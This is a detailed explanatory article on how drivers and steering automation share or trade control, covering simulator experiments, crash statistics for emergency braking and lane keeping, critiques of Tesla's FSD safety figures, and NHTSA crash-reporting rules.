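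In a shared system, a motor turns the steering wheel towards an angle that the software has calculated. The motor behaves like a spring, so its pull grows with the gap between that target angle and the wheel's position. If the driver is already steering to the target, she feels little force beyond the usual feedback from the road. If she steers elsewhere, she feels a pull towards the target. She can yield by relaxing her arms, or resist by gripping harder and tensing her muscles.

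The tyres also pull the wheel back towards the centre, and the wheel settles where all the forces balance. If we treat the driver's arms as a spring too, the result is

wheel angle = (M × machine's target + D × driver's target) / (M + D + R),

where M, D and R are the stiffness of the motor, the driver's arms and the road's centring pull. The wheel ends up at a weighted average of the two targets, slightly reduced by the road. Whichever side is stiffer has more say.

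Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, tested a soft motor setting of 5.96 newton metres per radian and a stiff one of 18.46, with the road's pull at 1.98. Suppose the software's target is 30 degrees to the left, to avoid a pedestrian, while the driver hasn't seen him and is trying to go straight. On a 38 cm steering wheel, the formula gives these results:

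| | Soft guidance | Stiff guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel angle if she relaxes | 23° | 27° |
| Wheel angle if she resists with a stiffness of 5.96 | 13° | 21° |
| Force she needs to hold the wheel straight | 16 newtons | 51 newtons |

The stiff motor turns the wheel much further with the same effort from the driver. Holding the wheel straight would take slightly more than the 50 newtons that international steering rules allow. Designers of a shared system can therefore divide final authority between the driver and the machine by choosing the stiffness, but any setting that makes it easier for the driver to correct the machine also makes it easier for her to spoil a correct manoeuvre.

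### Soft and stiff guidance in an emergency

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Toyota Research Institute measured this trade-off with 48 people in a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 60 km/h. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle moved into the lane about one second ahead, and the machine steered left around it. Sixteen people had soft guidance and 16 had stiff guidance. For the other 16, the steering wheel was disconnected during the manoeuvre, so they could feel the machine steering but couldn't affect the car.

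Each person met eight obstacles that the machine handled correctly. In the last trial it failed. For half the people it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the others it steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Soft guidance | Stiff guidance | Disconnected wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine steers correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Machine does nothing | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
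| Machine steers into traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The differences in the middle row could be due to chance, but those in the other two rows are statistically significant. With soft guidance, people hit 23 percent of the obstacles that the machine would have avoided on its own. Most people couldn't stop the machine from steering into traffic when the guidance was stiff.

Neither the person nor the machine could brake in the experiment. The machine began to steer 17 m before the obstacle. A real car braking at 8 m/s² needs 17.4 m to stop from 60 km/h, so if it braked at once it would hit the obstacle at less than 10 km/h. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when a person and a motor apply conflicting forces to a steering wheel, but it doesn't establish that swerving was the best response.

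### An obstacle course with two imperfect drivers

An earlier Michigan experiment compared shared steering with both ways of taking turns. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) asked 11 people to steer a simulated military vehicle along an 850 m track at 36 km/h. They had to follow the centre line and avoid ten obstacles, each appearing 40 m ahead. On every run, two randomly chosen obstacles were invisible to the person, and the machine could not detect another two. The participants knew this would happen but did not know where.

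They drove three times under each of three arrangements:

- Under Autopilot (the researchers' label, unrelated to Tesla's product), the machine steered until the person pressed a button on the wheel.
- Under Active Safety, the person steered until the machine predicted a collision, and then a stiffer motor tried to take over. This is close to an emergency override system.
- Under Haptic Shared Control, both steered throughout, and the person could overpower the motor.

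The team also tested the people and the machine alone.

| Obstacles hit | Both could detect it | Only the machine could | Only the person could | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | – | 66 of 330 |
| Machine alone | 0 of 24 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 30 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |
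| Haptic Shared Control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |

Having any second driver was far better than having none. When the person couldn't see the obstacles, the team did worst under Active Safety, hitting 29 percent of them. The motor began to steer around an obstacle, but people were often unwilling to give up the wheel, and some held on until they hit the obstacle. Under Autopilot the machine was already steering, so people let it continue.

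When the machine couldn't detect the obstacle, the team did worst under Autopilot. They hit only one obstacle, but they avoided the rest later and with wider swerves, which on a real road could put them in someone else's lane. People took time to realise that the machine had failed and to press the button, so they left the centre line only 8.3 m before the obstacle on average, compared with 11 m under Active Safety.

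Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that shared steering performed best overall. It had the fewest collisions, but collisions didn't differ significantly across the steering arrangements overall. The evidence for smoother avoidance is somewhat better, although shared steering's advantage over Autopilot was only just statistically significant. The study had 11 participants, so it would be unwise to rank shared steering firmly above Autopilot.

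The first column shows that neither the people nor the machine, driving alone, hit any obstacle they could detect, but together they hit nine of the 594 that both could detect. In the crash-rate formula, these collisions belong to w, the crashes that a second driver causes.

The Active Safety result points to a risk for systems like Guardian. A driver who needs rescuing often hasn't seen the danger, so the car seems to her to be swerving for no reason. The system then has to either overpower her, which is dangerous when it is wrong, or give her a reason to yield. The warning that Guardian sounded in Toyota's demonstrations might give her that reason, but the Michigan team didn't test a warning.

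### Silent failures in the Delft simulator

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology studied whether drivers feel in control of a partially automated car and responsible for it, in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Twenty-four people in virtual reality headsets drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a country road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. Each person drove once by hand, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. In every automated trial, the automation steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

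In the traded version, the motor stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque. That is a force of about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. Once her torque had stayed below the threshold for a second, the motor gradually took over again. In the shared version, the motor kept guiding the wheel while she corrected its steering.

Drivers reacted sooner, used less force, and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist with shared control than with traded control. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the team measured it. They counted a reaction as starting when the driver opposed the motor in shared control, but when authority switched to the driver in traded control. The time margin doesn't have this problem and matters more for safety, though the statistical evidence for a difference in it was weaker.

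The team had expected less conflict at the wheel with shared control but found no clear difference. In both modes, the more drivers and the motor pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car had understood them. The car followed a prerecorded path and took no account of their intentions. George and colleagues point out that careful tuning can make drivers feel understood even when the software doesn't adapt to them. This could make a car more pleasant to drive, but it could also lead drivers to trust the software more than they should.

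Drivers also rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the machine and working with it. The team had not predicted these differences, so a further experiment is needed to confirm them. Contrary to the team's prediction, drivers who reacted later reported more control, so a driver's sense of control is a poor measure of her safety. A late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge.

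Ratings of responsibility were fairly high under both shared and traded control and did not differ clearly. In written comments, one person reported feeling less responsible under traded control when not actively steering, and another reported feeling less responsible when the shared wheel seemed to force a move.

George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary evidence for their method of measuring control. Their volunteers were mostly students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, and faced no real danger. They could steer but not brake, and answered only one question about each complex idea, such as responsibility. The traded version lacked the takeover warnings that a real car might give. Only the machine was ever in error, so the experiment doesn't show how shared control performs when the person is wrong. The Michigan drivers who spoiled 29 correct manoeuvres are better evidence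 on that.

### The debate over sharing and trading

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote *Shared control versus traded control in driving* after debating the subject in front of their students for ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. They start from six pitfalls of automation.

| Pitfall | The case for sharing | The case for trading |
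|---|---|---|
| Loss of awareness of the road or of what the machine is doing | The driver feels the machine's steering continuously | The force may be too weak to feel, so she may not know whether the system is on |
| Loss of skill | She keeps practising | Guided practice may also weaken skill |
| Too little work, then suddenly too much | Her workload stays steadier | Status lights and hands-on warnings add work |
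| Behavioural adaptation, such as driving faster because the car feels safer | Designers can anticipate it | In one simulator, drivers averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 without |
| Misuse, or relying on the machine too much | She feels its limits | Serious failures are rare, and investigators learn from them |
| Disuse, or switching off a useful machine | She can correct it without switching it off | Opposing forces annoy people |

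Some of these pitfalls are well known but less well supported by evidence. De Winter found little experimental evidence that automation erodes skill. In a 1958 laboratory study, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years had become worse at it, but recovered in about 15 minutes. A driver who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time to recover her skill.

Abbink mainly argues that a driver who must catch the machine's errors should never stop steering. Airline pilots can trade control because they have extensive training, strict procedures and usually much more time. Abbink cites a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over reacted too late.

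De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a bend is extremely unlikely, and that shared steering achieves little the rest of the time. On a narrow road in one simulator, drivers averaged 7.4 cm from the lane centre with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. A machine can stay closer to the centre alone, and when a person shares the steering, her mistakes still affect the car's path.

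He supports this with the Michigan emergency results. If a machine faced 1,000 emergencies and steered correctly in 99 percent of them but into traffic in the rest, the collision rates in that experiment would imply 10 crashes with the wheel disconnected, 55 with stiff guidance and 228 with soft guidance. Even if the machine steered correctly only 75 percent of the time, disconnecting the driver would still result in slightly fewer crashes.

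This calculation has a serious flaw because it assumes that wrong swerves are limited to a small share of emergencies. In the experiment, the machine steered into traffic when there was no emergency, and a real system could do that on any stretch of road. At the same collision rates, soft guidance leads to the fewest crashes once the machine swerves wrongly more than about 360 times for every 1,000 real emergencies. Even a good system could exceed this, since the best guard in the earlier illustration intervened needlessly seven times for each crash it prevented. The figure of 360 is rough, because many wrong swerves would hit nothing and the rates for them come from only eight people per group. Still, de Winter's conclusion holds only for a machine with very few false alarms.

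Abbink and de Winter also disagree about whether automatic emergency braking belongs in the debate. Abbink leaves it out because it acts only at the last moment and nobody relies on it to keep a safe distance. De Winter accuses him of removing the best counterexample. Abbink's distinction is sensible, but de Winter is right that emergency braking is traded control and that it works. It works because the system takes control only briefly, the danger is relatively easy to recognise, and the driver has had little chance to stop paying attention.

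#### Where they agree

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between shared steering and taking turns depends on how complex the surroundings are. Taking turns is better on a well-structured road, where the automation can warn the driver long before it reaches its limits. Sharing is better where those limits are hard to predict, because the driver can correct an error as it happens. In the most complex traffic, the driver should steer alone. The graph accompanying this proposal is hypothetical, so designers can't use it to locate the boundaries between these conditions.

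Abbink accepts traded control once the software is reliable enough for a carmaker to take responsibility while the software is on. A test-track study partly supports both approaches. In the study, the automated car steered uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, the system switched off when drivers took over, while with shared control they had to push against the steering motor. Both approaches can be annoying, but the drivers preferred shared control.

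Under Petermeijer's rule, a supervised system that drives through towns needs either shared steering or a driver who always keeps her hands near the wheel. Tesla's Full Self-Driving takes turns with the driver in towns. Better software has fewer silent failures, as de Winter expected, but it doesn't give the driver more notice of those that remain.

### Shared steering as a teacher

Toyota Research Institute has also helped the University of Michigan use shared steering to teach people to drive better on their own. In Pratt's golf example, the parent uses less force as the child improves. Shen, Yu and colleagues built a steering wheel that similarly uses less force as the driver improves (*Cyber Racing Coach*, 2025).

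The system applies three forces to the steering wheel and changes their proportions with the level of help. One turns the wheel towards the machine's target, another imitates the pull of the tyres, and the third cancels the driver's own force. At full help, the driver's force is cancelled completely, so the machine steers alone. As the level falls, the cancelling force disappears first, and then the force towards the target fades until the driver feels only the imitated pull of the tyres.

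Forty-eight people practised on a simulated racetrack for 25 runs while the machine controlled the speed. One group had no steering help, another had full help throughout, and a third had help that faded from full to none at a pace that depended partly on their scores. After a ten-minute break, everyone drove eight runs alone.

| Training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
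| No help | 43.5 | 68.0 |
| Full help | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | 86.8 |

The fading group improved by 37 points and completed every lap in the final test. The other two groups improved by about 24 points each. People with full help had scored about 95 by the end of training, but they lost much of that performance when the help was removed.

This supports de Winter's worry about guided practice, but at full help the machine cancelled people's steering, so they weren't sharing control. Ordinary shared steering, which lets the driver contribute, might preserve skill better. Shen and colleagues tested people only ten minutes after training, on the track where they had practised, so we don't know whether the skill would last or help anyone avoid a crash on a motorway.

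### From the simulator to the road

A simulator lets researchers test every driver with the same steering fault in the same place, and drivers can crash without getting hurt. Its results on how the driver's and the motor's forces interact should therefore carry over to real cars, at least in the direction of the effects. A stiff motor will also be harder to overpower on a motorway, and a startled driver may still resist it.

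Results that depend on attention are much less likely to carry over. In the Delft experiment the machine failed once every 1.4 km, more than 10,000 times as often as a machine that makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles. The Delft drivers knew that the machine might cause a collision and soon saw it make an error that could have caused one. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their obstacle course, where people expected a fault rate of 20 percent and barely had time to recover from one obstacle before the next.

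Owners of cars already on sale offer some evidence about longer use. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver steers within her lane, whereas Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped steering when IIHS tested them. For *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) showed 1,260 owners of these systems videos of their own make of car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. When the pickup weaved in and out of its lane, owners of the systems that share steering were 48 percent less likely than the other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel.

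The absolute difference is smaller than that sounds. About 10 percent of Tesla and General Motors owners said they would keep their hands off, compared with 7 percent of Ford owners and 3 percent of Nissan owners. The survey relied on drivers' own predictions of what they would do, and people who buy different cars may differ in other ways. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests a plausible reason for the difference: drivers may avoid steering if they have to keep switching the system back on.

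Most owners in every group believed their system shared the steering, whether or not it did. But only 13 to 18 percent preferred to be involved in steering, while about two-thirds or more wanted the system to handle things by itself, so requiring drivers to steer continuously would go against what most of these owners want.

Drivers may also stop doing their share of the steering. De Winter and his co-authors give Volvo's Pilot Assist as an example of haptic shared control already on sale. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of people who used it on real roads. At first they showed little or no more disengagement than when driving manually. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. A driver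 who has let go of the wheel applies no force to it and feels none from it, so she is back to supervising. The Michigan and Delft comparisons of steering arrangements took at most a couple of hours per person, which is too short for this habit to develop.

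## What crash data show about each arrangement

Unlike simulator studies, crash records cover years of ordinary driving, but they rarely include what the driver and the software did in the last few seconds before the crash. Researchers therefore mostly compare cars that have a system with similar cars without it. This works better for emergency systems, which usually stay on for the whole trip, than for supervised systems, which the driver may hardly use.

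### Measuring the machines that guard people

Electronic stability control has one of the largest measured effects on crashes. In 2007 NHTSA estimated, by comparing the same models before and after their makers added it, that it prevented 34 percent of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59 percent in SUVs. The United States has required it on new cars since the 2012 model year. Its task is also unusually well defined, because it compares where the driver is steering with how the car is rotating and doesn't have to recognise a pedestrian or predict what another driver will do.

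For newer systems, the best evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses nine carmakers' lists of the safety features on 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts matched these cars to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in crashes.

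Police reports don't show how far each car had travelled, so the analysts estimated it from crashes in which another driver ran into the back of the car. Because emergency braking does little to prevent these crashes, their number is a rough measure of how much a group of cars is on the road.

Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with emergency braking are hit from behind 500 times. If the braking had no effect, we would expect the cars that have it to hit the vehicle ahead about 500 times. If they do so only 255 times, emergency braking has cut these crashes by 49 percent. The analysts also adjusted for differences such as driver age, weather, speed limit and type of car.

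The table gives the reductions they found. Each feature counts only against the type of crash it is meant to prevent.

| Feature | Type of crash | Crashes with / without the feature | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Car hits the vehicle ahead | 115,223 / 467,498 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 4,173 / 13,047 | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
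| Lane departure warning only | Car leaves the road alone | 19,399 / 127,252 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | Car leaves the road alone | 29,414 / 127,252 | 5.3% | 9.2% | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Car leaves the road alone | 16,570 / 127,252 | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

The sample sizes are for all crashes. For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because people often don't report the others.

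#### Emergency braking

For rear-end crashes, the PARTS result implies that m in the crash-rate formula, the share of errors missed, is about 0.51. Emergency braking doesn't account for all the errors caught, because every car that had it also had a collision warning, and some drivers will have braked in response to the warning.

Emergency braking has also improved. It reduced crashes by 45.5 percent in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6 percent in cars from 2021 to 2023. It prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes, possibly because many of them involve speeds too high for the systems to handle.

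Emergency braking can also cause crashes, which the formula counts as w. If a car brakes for no reason and another vehicle hits it from behind, the crash goes into the comparison group. Many such crashes would make emergency braking look better than it is, because they would inflate the estimate of how much cars with the system were driven.

MITRE (2025), the non-profit organisation that runs PARTS, tested a way round this problem by using each car's mileage, collected through its data connection or at dealer visits. NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the partnership, gives the reduction as 50 percent by the mileage method and 48 percent by the usual one. Taken at face value, these figures mean cars with emergency braking were hit from behind about 4 percent less often per mile than cars without it (0.50 divided by 0.52 is 0.96). So there is no sign that needless braking causes enough crashes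 to cancel much of the benefit.

#### Pedestrians and difficult conditions

Pedestrian braking has a far smaller effect, reducing crashes by an estimated 8.5 percent, with a plausible range of 3.6 to 13.2 percent. That estimate implies that the driver and the machine together still miss more than nine in ten of the errors that lead to these crashes. A pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van and leave the car no room to stop, whereas a car ahead is usually visible for a while before it becomes a hazard. Most American pedestrian deaths also happen in the dark, when cameras work least well.

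PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for conditions where these systems may need improvement. Cars with emergency braking made up an unexpectedly large share of rear-end crashes involving older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists aged 15 to 19.

The result for wintry roads makes sense, because a car on ice needs much more room to stop than software tuned for dry roads would allow. But these results can only suggest how effective the systems are, because the analysts didn't know whether a system was on and didn't account for how the systems improved over the years.

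#### Lane departure

Lane keeping prevents about 5 percent of crashes in which a single car leaves the road. Drivers switch it off more often than they do emergency braking, which probably hides part of its effect. If only half of drivers leave it on, a 5 percent reduction across all cars would mean a reduction of about 10 percent for those who use it. Warnings alone had no clear effect, perhaps because a driver who has fallen asleep may not react in time.

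An analysis of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022, also published by NHTSA, found that models with lane keeping were 24 percent less likely to be in a fatal crash of this kind than models without it. The uncertainty range is 2 to 42 percent, so the result is compatible with the much smaller PARTS estimates.

### Where the American braking rule stands

American carmakers fitted emergency braking widely before any law required it. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily pledged to put it on nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Stellantis, the last to finish, met the goal with the heavy vehicles it built between September 2025 and August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

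The 2024 federal rule is stricter. It requires systems that activate at up to 90 mph and avoid collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. Large carmakers have to comply by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment before the agency decides, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound settled.

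The agency wants the delay because 2025 models couldn't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light in preliminary tests. It is also asking for data on needless braking, which matters more as the required speeds rise. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

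Nearly every new car already has some form of emergency braking, so the delay mainly affects how well it must work. Pedestrians have the most to lose from it because current systems protect them least.

### Looking for a benefit from partial automation

A car with a supervised system normally has emergency braking too, and the emergency system may be the reason for a low crash rate. A fair study therefore has to test whether partial automation prevents any crashes that the crash-avoidance features would not prevent on their own.

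In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an insurance research body affiliated with IIHS, compared claims for damage to other people's property among cars with different driver assistance features. Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* gives the results. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with emergency braking and collision warning had 8 percent fewer claims than those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. Among BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, emergency braking accounted for a 13 percent reduction, and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus had no statistically significant effect beyond that.

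Insurance claims have a weakness as evidence about partial automation, because they include crashes in car parks and on streets where nobody would use it. If owners used it for 20 percent of their driving and it prevented a quarter of the crashes that would otherwise happen during that driving, total claims would fall by at most about 5 percent. The fall would probably be smaller, because people mostly use partial automation on motorways, where crashes are rarer. An analyst could easily miss an effect of that size.

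IIHS therefore examined rear-end and lane-departure crashes involving the same vehicles on the motorways and major roads these systems are designed for. It again found no convincing benefit beyond the crash-avoidance features (IIHS, 2024). David Harkey, the institute's president, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

The PARTS results support the same conclusion. Lane centring is the part of a Level 2 system that steers continuously. Cars with both lane centring and lane keeping had road-departure crashes 4.4 percent less often than cars with neither, while cars with only lane keeping and warnings had them 5.3 percent less often. The difference is well within the margin of error. However, many of these crashes happen on rural roads, where drivers may not use lane centring.

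The lack of a visible benefit has two plausible explanations. The emergency features may already prevent most of the crashes that steadier driving would have prevented. Or the machine may make fewer errors than the person did, while the person becomes worse at catching those that remain. Crash totals can't distinguish between them, because both lead to the same number of crashes.

HLDI (2019) found early signs that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, and suggested that it might encourage drivers to use adaptive cruise control more, but the later studies didn't confirm this. Those studies cover older cars that could follow a lane but couldn't stop at a red light or turn at a junction. They are weak evidence about today's Full Self-Driving, which could be safer because its software is better or more dangerous because it drives in towns.

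### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla reports a much larger benefit. Its chief financial officer has reportedly called a car on FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk has shown a chart with "85% less crashes". An 85 percent reduction would mean a car on FSD travels about 6.7 times as far between crashes.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) draws largely on a Reuters investigation and explains how Tesla calculated its figures. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed and FSD was on at the time or had been on in the previous five seconds. It then compared their rate with a national figure for crashes that required a vehicle to be towed.

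#### Crash definition and newer cars

A crash can easily leave a car undriveable without setting off an airbag. The national figure therefore includes many milder crashes that Tesla left out of its own count, which makes FSD look safer. The senators point out that federal data has a separate category for airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made a direct comparison. They suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure on purpose, but the fact that a better one was available doesn't prove that.

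Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. Many older cars lack automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. So even with a person driving, a new car from almost any maker would crash less often than the national average.

#### The five-second window

One reasonable argument for a short window is that a driver who switched FSD off 20 seconds ago is responsible for her own driving. But she may have taken over because the system had put the car in a dangerous position. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined 55 accidental switch-offs. Twelve came more than five seconds before the crash, so a five-second window would have missed 22 percent of those crashes.

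Tesla also depends on the car to send data after a crash, which it can't do if its communication equipment is destroyed. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor reception or damage can keep it from recording some events. These gaps would lower the count most for the worst crashes.

#### Road type and driver age

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than town streets, so a system that people use mostly on motorways will look safe even if it makes no difference. Suppose everyone crashes once per million miles on motorways and four times in towns, whether or not the system is on. If 90 percent of the system's miles are on motorways, against 30 percent of the miles people drive by hand, the totals come out like this:

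| | Motorway miles | Town miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Person driving by hand | 30% | 70% | 3.1 |

The system prevents no crashes, even though it appears to prevent 58 percent of them. The driver's age can also make the system look safer than it is, because teenagers crash far more often than middle-aged people and are less likely to own a new Tesla.

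Tesla's revised method, from November 2025, partly addresses this by separating motorways from other roads and giving rates for manually driven Teslas, which are a much better comparison than the national fleet. But drivers choose when to use FSD, so if they switch it off in heavy snow or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as human driving.

#### How the errors multiply

Several moderate biases can together produce a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that towed-vehicle crashes are 1.8 times as common as airbag crashes, and that the national fleet crashes 1.4 times as often as new cars. Suppose also that easier roads make the system look 1.5 times as safe, and that more experienced drivers make it look 1.2 times as safe. Multiplied, these four factors would make a system with no effect on safety look about 4.5 times as safe as a person.

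With the same made-up factors, a claimed 6.7-fold advantage would shrink to about 1.5-fold, which is still a third fewer crashes. The objections therefore don't show that FSD is dangerous, or even that it has no benefit. The senators don't estimate how much each choice matters, and nobody outside Tesla has the data to calculate it.

### What 24 million Dutch kilometres can reveal

Newer data come from the Netherlands, where drivers are monitored more strictly. After approving FSD there, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with no "relevant incidents".

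A distance of 24 million km is too short to show much about deaths. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving over that distance would result in 0.16 deaths on average, with an 85 percent chance of none. The expected number is lower still on Dutch roads, which have fewer deaths per kilometre.

| If FSD's death rate were | Expected deaths in 24 million km | Chance of seeing none |
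|---|---|---|
| The same as the American average | 0.16 | 85% |
| Five times as high | 0.8 | 44% |
| Ten times as high | 1.6 | 20% |
| Eighteen times as high | 2.9 | 5% |

A record without deaths therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system is less than about 18 times as deadly as the average American driver. The cars would need to cover about 440 million km without a death to show that FSD is no deadlier than that driver. If each of the 40,000 cars drove 10,000 km a year on FSD, that would take a little over a year, so the Dutch data could soon become much more useful.

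Injuries are more common and could reveal more. At the American rate, the same distance would lead to about 11 reported injuries. If RDW means that nobody was hurt in any crash with FSD on, the result is impressive but surprising, because even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit by someone else. RDW may be counting only incidents in which the system or its supervision was at fault, but it doesn't define "relevant" in its explanation.

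The cars had also averaged only about 600 km each on the system, so many of their drivers were still getting used to it. Drivers tend to supervise less carefully after a month or more of use.

### The American crash-reporting order

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, American carmakers have to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact. It also includes some crashes that had little to do with the system. At 70 mph a car travels more than 900 m in 30 seconds, so a driver could switch the system off, drive by hand for most of that distance and then cause a crash by her own mistake.

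A report that the system was "engaged" doesn't establish that it was on at the moment of impact, that it made an error, or that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. In the Katy crash, for example, the driver had engaged FSD but was pressing the accelerator all the way down. Such a report also doesn't show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

The order also doesn't provide a crash rate, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. If one company reports 100 crashes and another reports ten, the first company's cars may have driven more than ten times as many miles with its system on. Its cars may also report crashes automatically, while the other company learns of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, which doesn't require mileage data, rather than a way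 to compare companies.

#### Two Teslas stopped on the motorway

A crash report filed under the order can reveal little about what happened, as two fatal crashes in October 2025 show. In both, a Tesla had stopped in a live motorway lane. Electrek matched news reports of the crashes to Tesla's filings.

The first crash happened at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October near Lake Mary, Florida. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* that a 2020 Model 3 was standing in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped the back of the car, which then hit the side of a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died at the scene. The Florida Highway Patrol said it didn't know why the car had stopped.

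According to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026), the second crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 31 October in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup rear-ended another 2020 Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway in clear weather. The Tesla's driver also died at the scene.

Tesla gave the system's status as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph in both filings. It redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area in the Florida filing. Popa reports the same three redactions in the Arizona filing.

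Lambert writes that Tesla's data can explain why the Florida car was there, because its driver assistance was on. But that alone doesn't explain why the car stopped. The driver may have stopped responding, and the car may then have halted in its lane, as Tesla designed it to. The software may instead have braked for something that wasn't there, or the car may have broken down.

The driver could even have stopped the car himself. Pressing the brake switches the system off, and braking from 70 mph at a moderate 3 m/s² takes about ten seconds. If the lorry had hit the car within the next 20 seconds, the crash would still have fallen within the order's 30-second window.

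The redacted description might show whether the car had been warning its driver, and the redacted software version could show whether other cars had the same fault.

*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar gap in the record of a New Jersey crash. A Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla reported that Autopilot/FSD was engaged but redacted the details.

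According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details as confidential business information. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether such claims are justified, and the senators asked why the agency allows them. A plain account of why a car stopped seems unlikely to help a competitor, though a company may have good reason to protect its software designs.

#### What a better comparison requires

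Researchers can do more with the fuller records available for Waymo's driverless taxis. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at IIHS read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 percent of the Level 4 crashes they studied met or might have met that standard. Counting the rest would have made the cars look much worse than human drivers, whose minor bumps rarely appear in police records.

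Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage to calculate its crash rate, which was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years. This result does not measure the safety of supervised systems, since a driverless taxi has no supervisor. But the same method would work for FSD if Tesla released its crash descriptions and its mileage by area.

### Comparing the two arrangements

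Research on Nissan and BMW cars comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. It compares drivers of similar cars, some with only an emergency system and some who could also switch on partial automation. The emergency systems reduced claims by 8 and 13 percent, and partial automation added no measurable benefit. On this evidence, someone choosing features for safety should want the emergency system and has no good reason to pay extra for partial automation.

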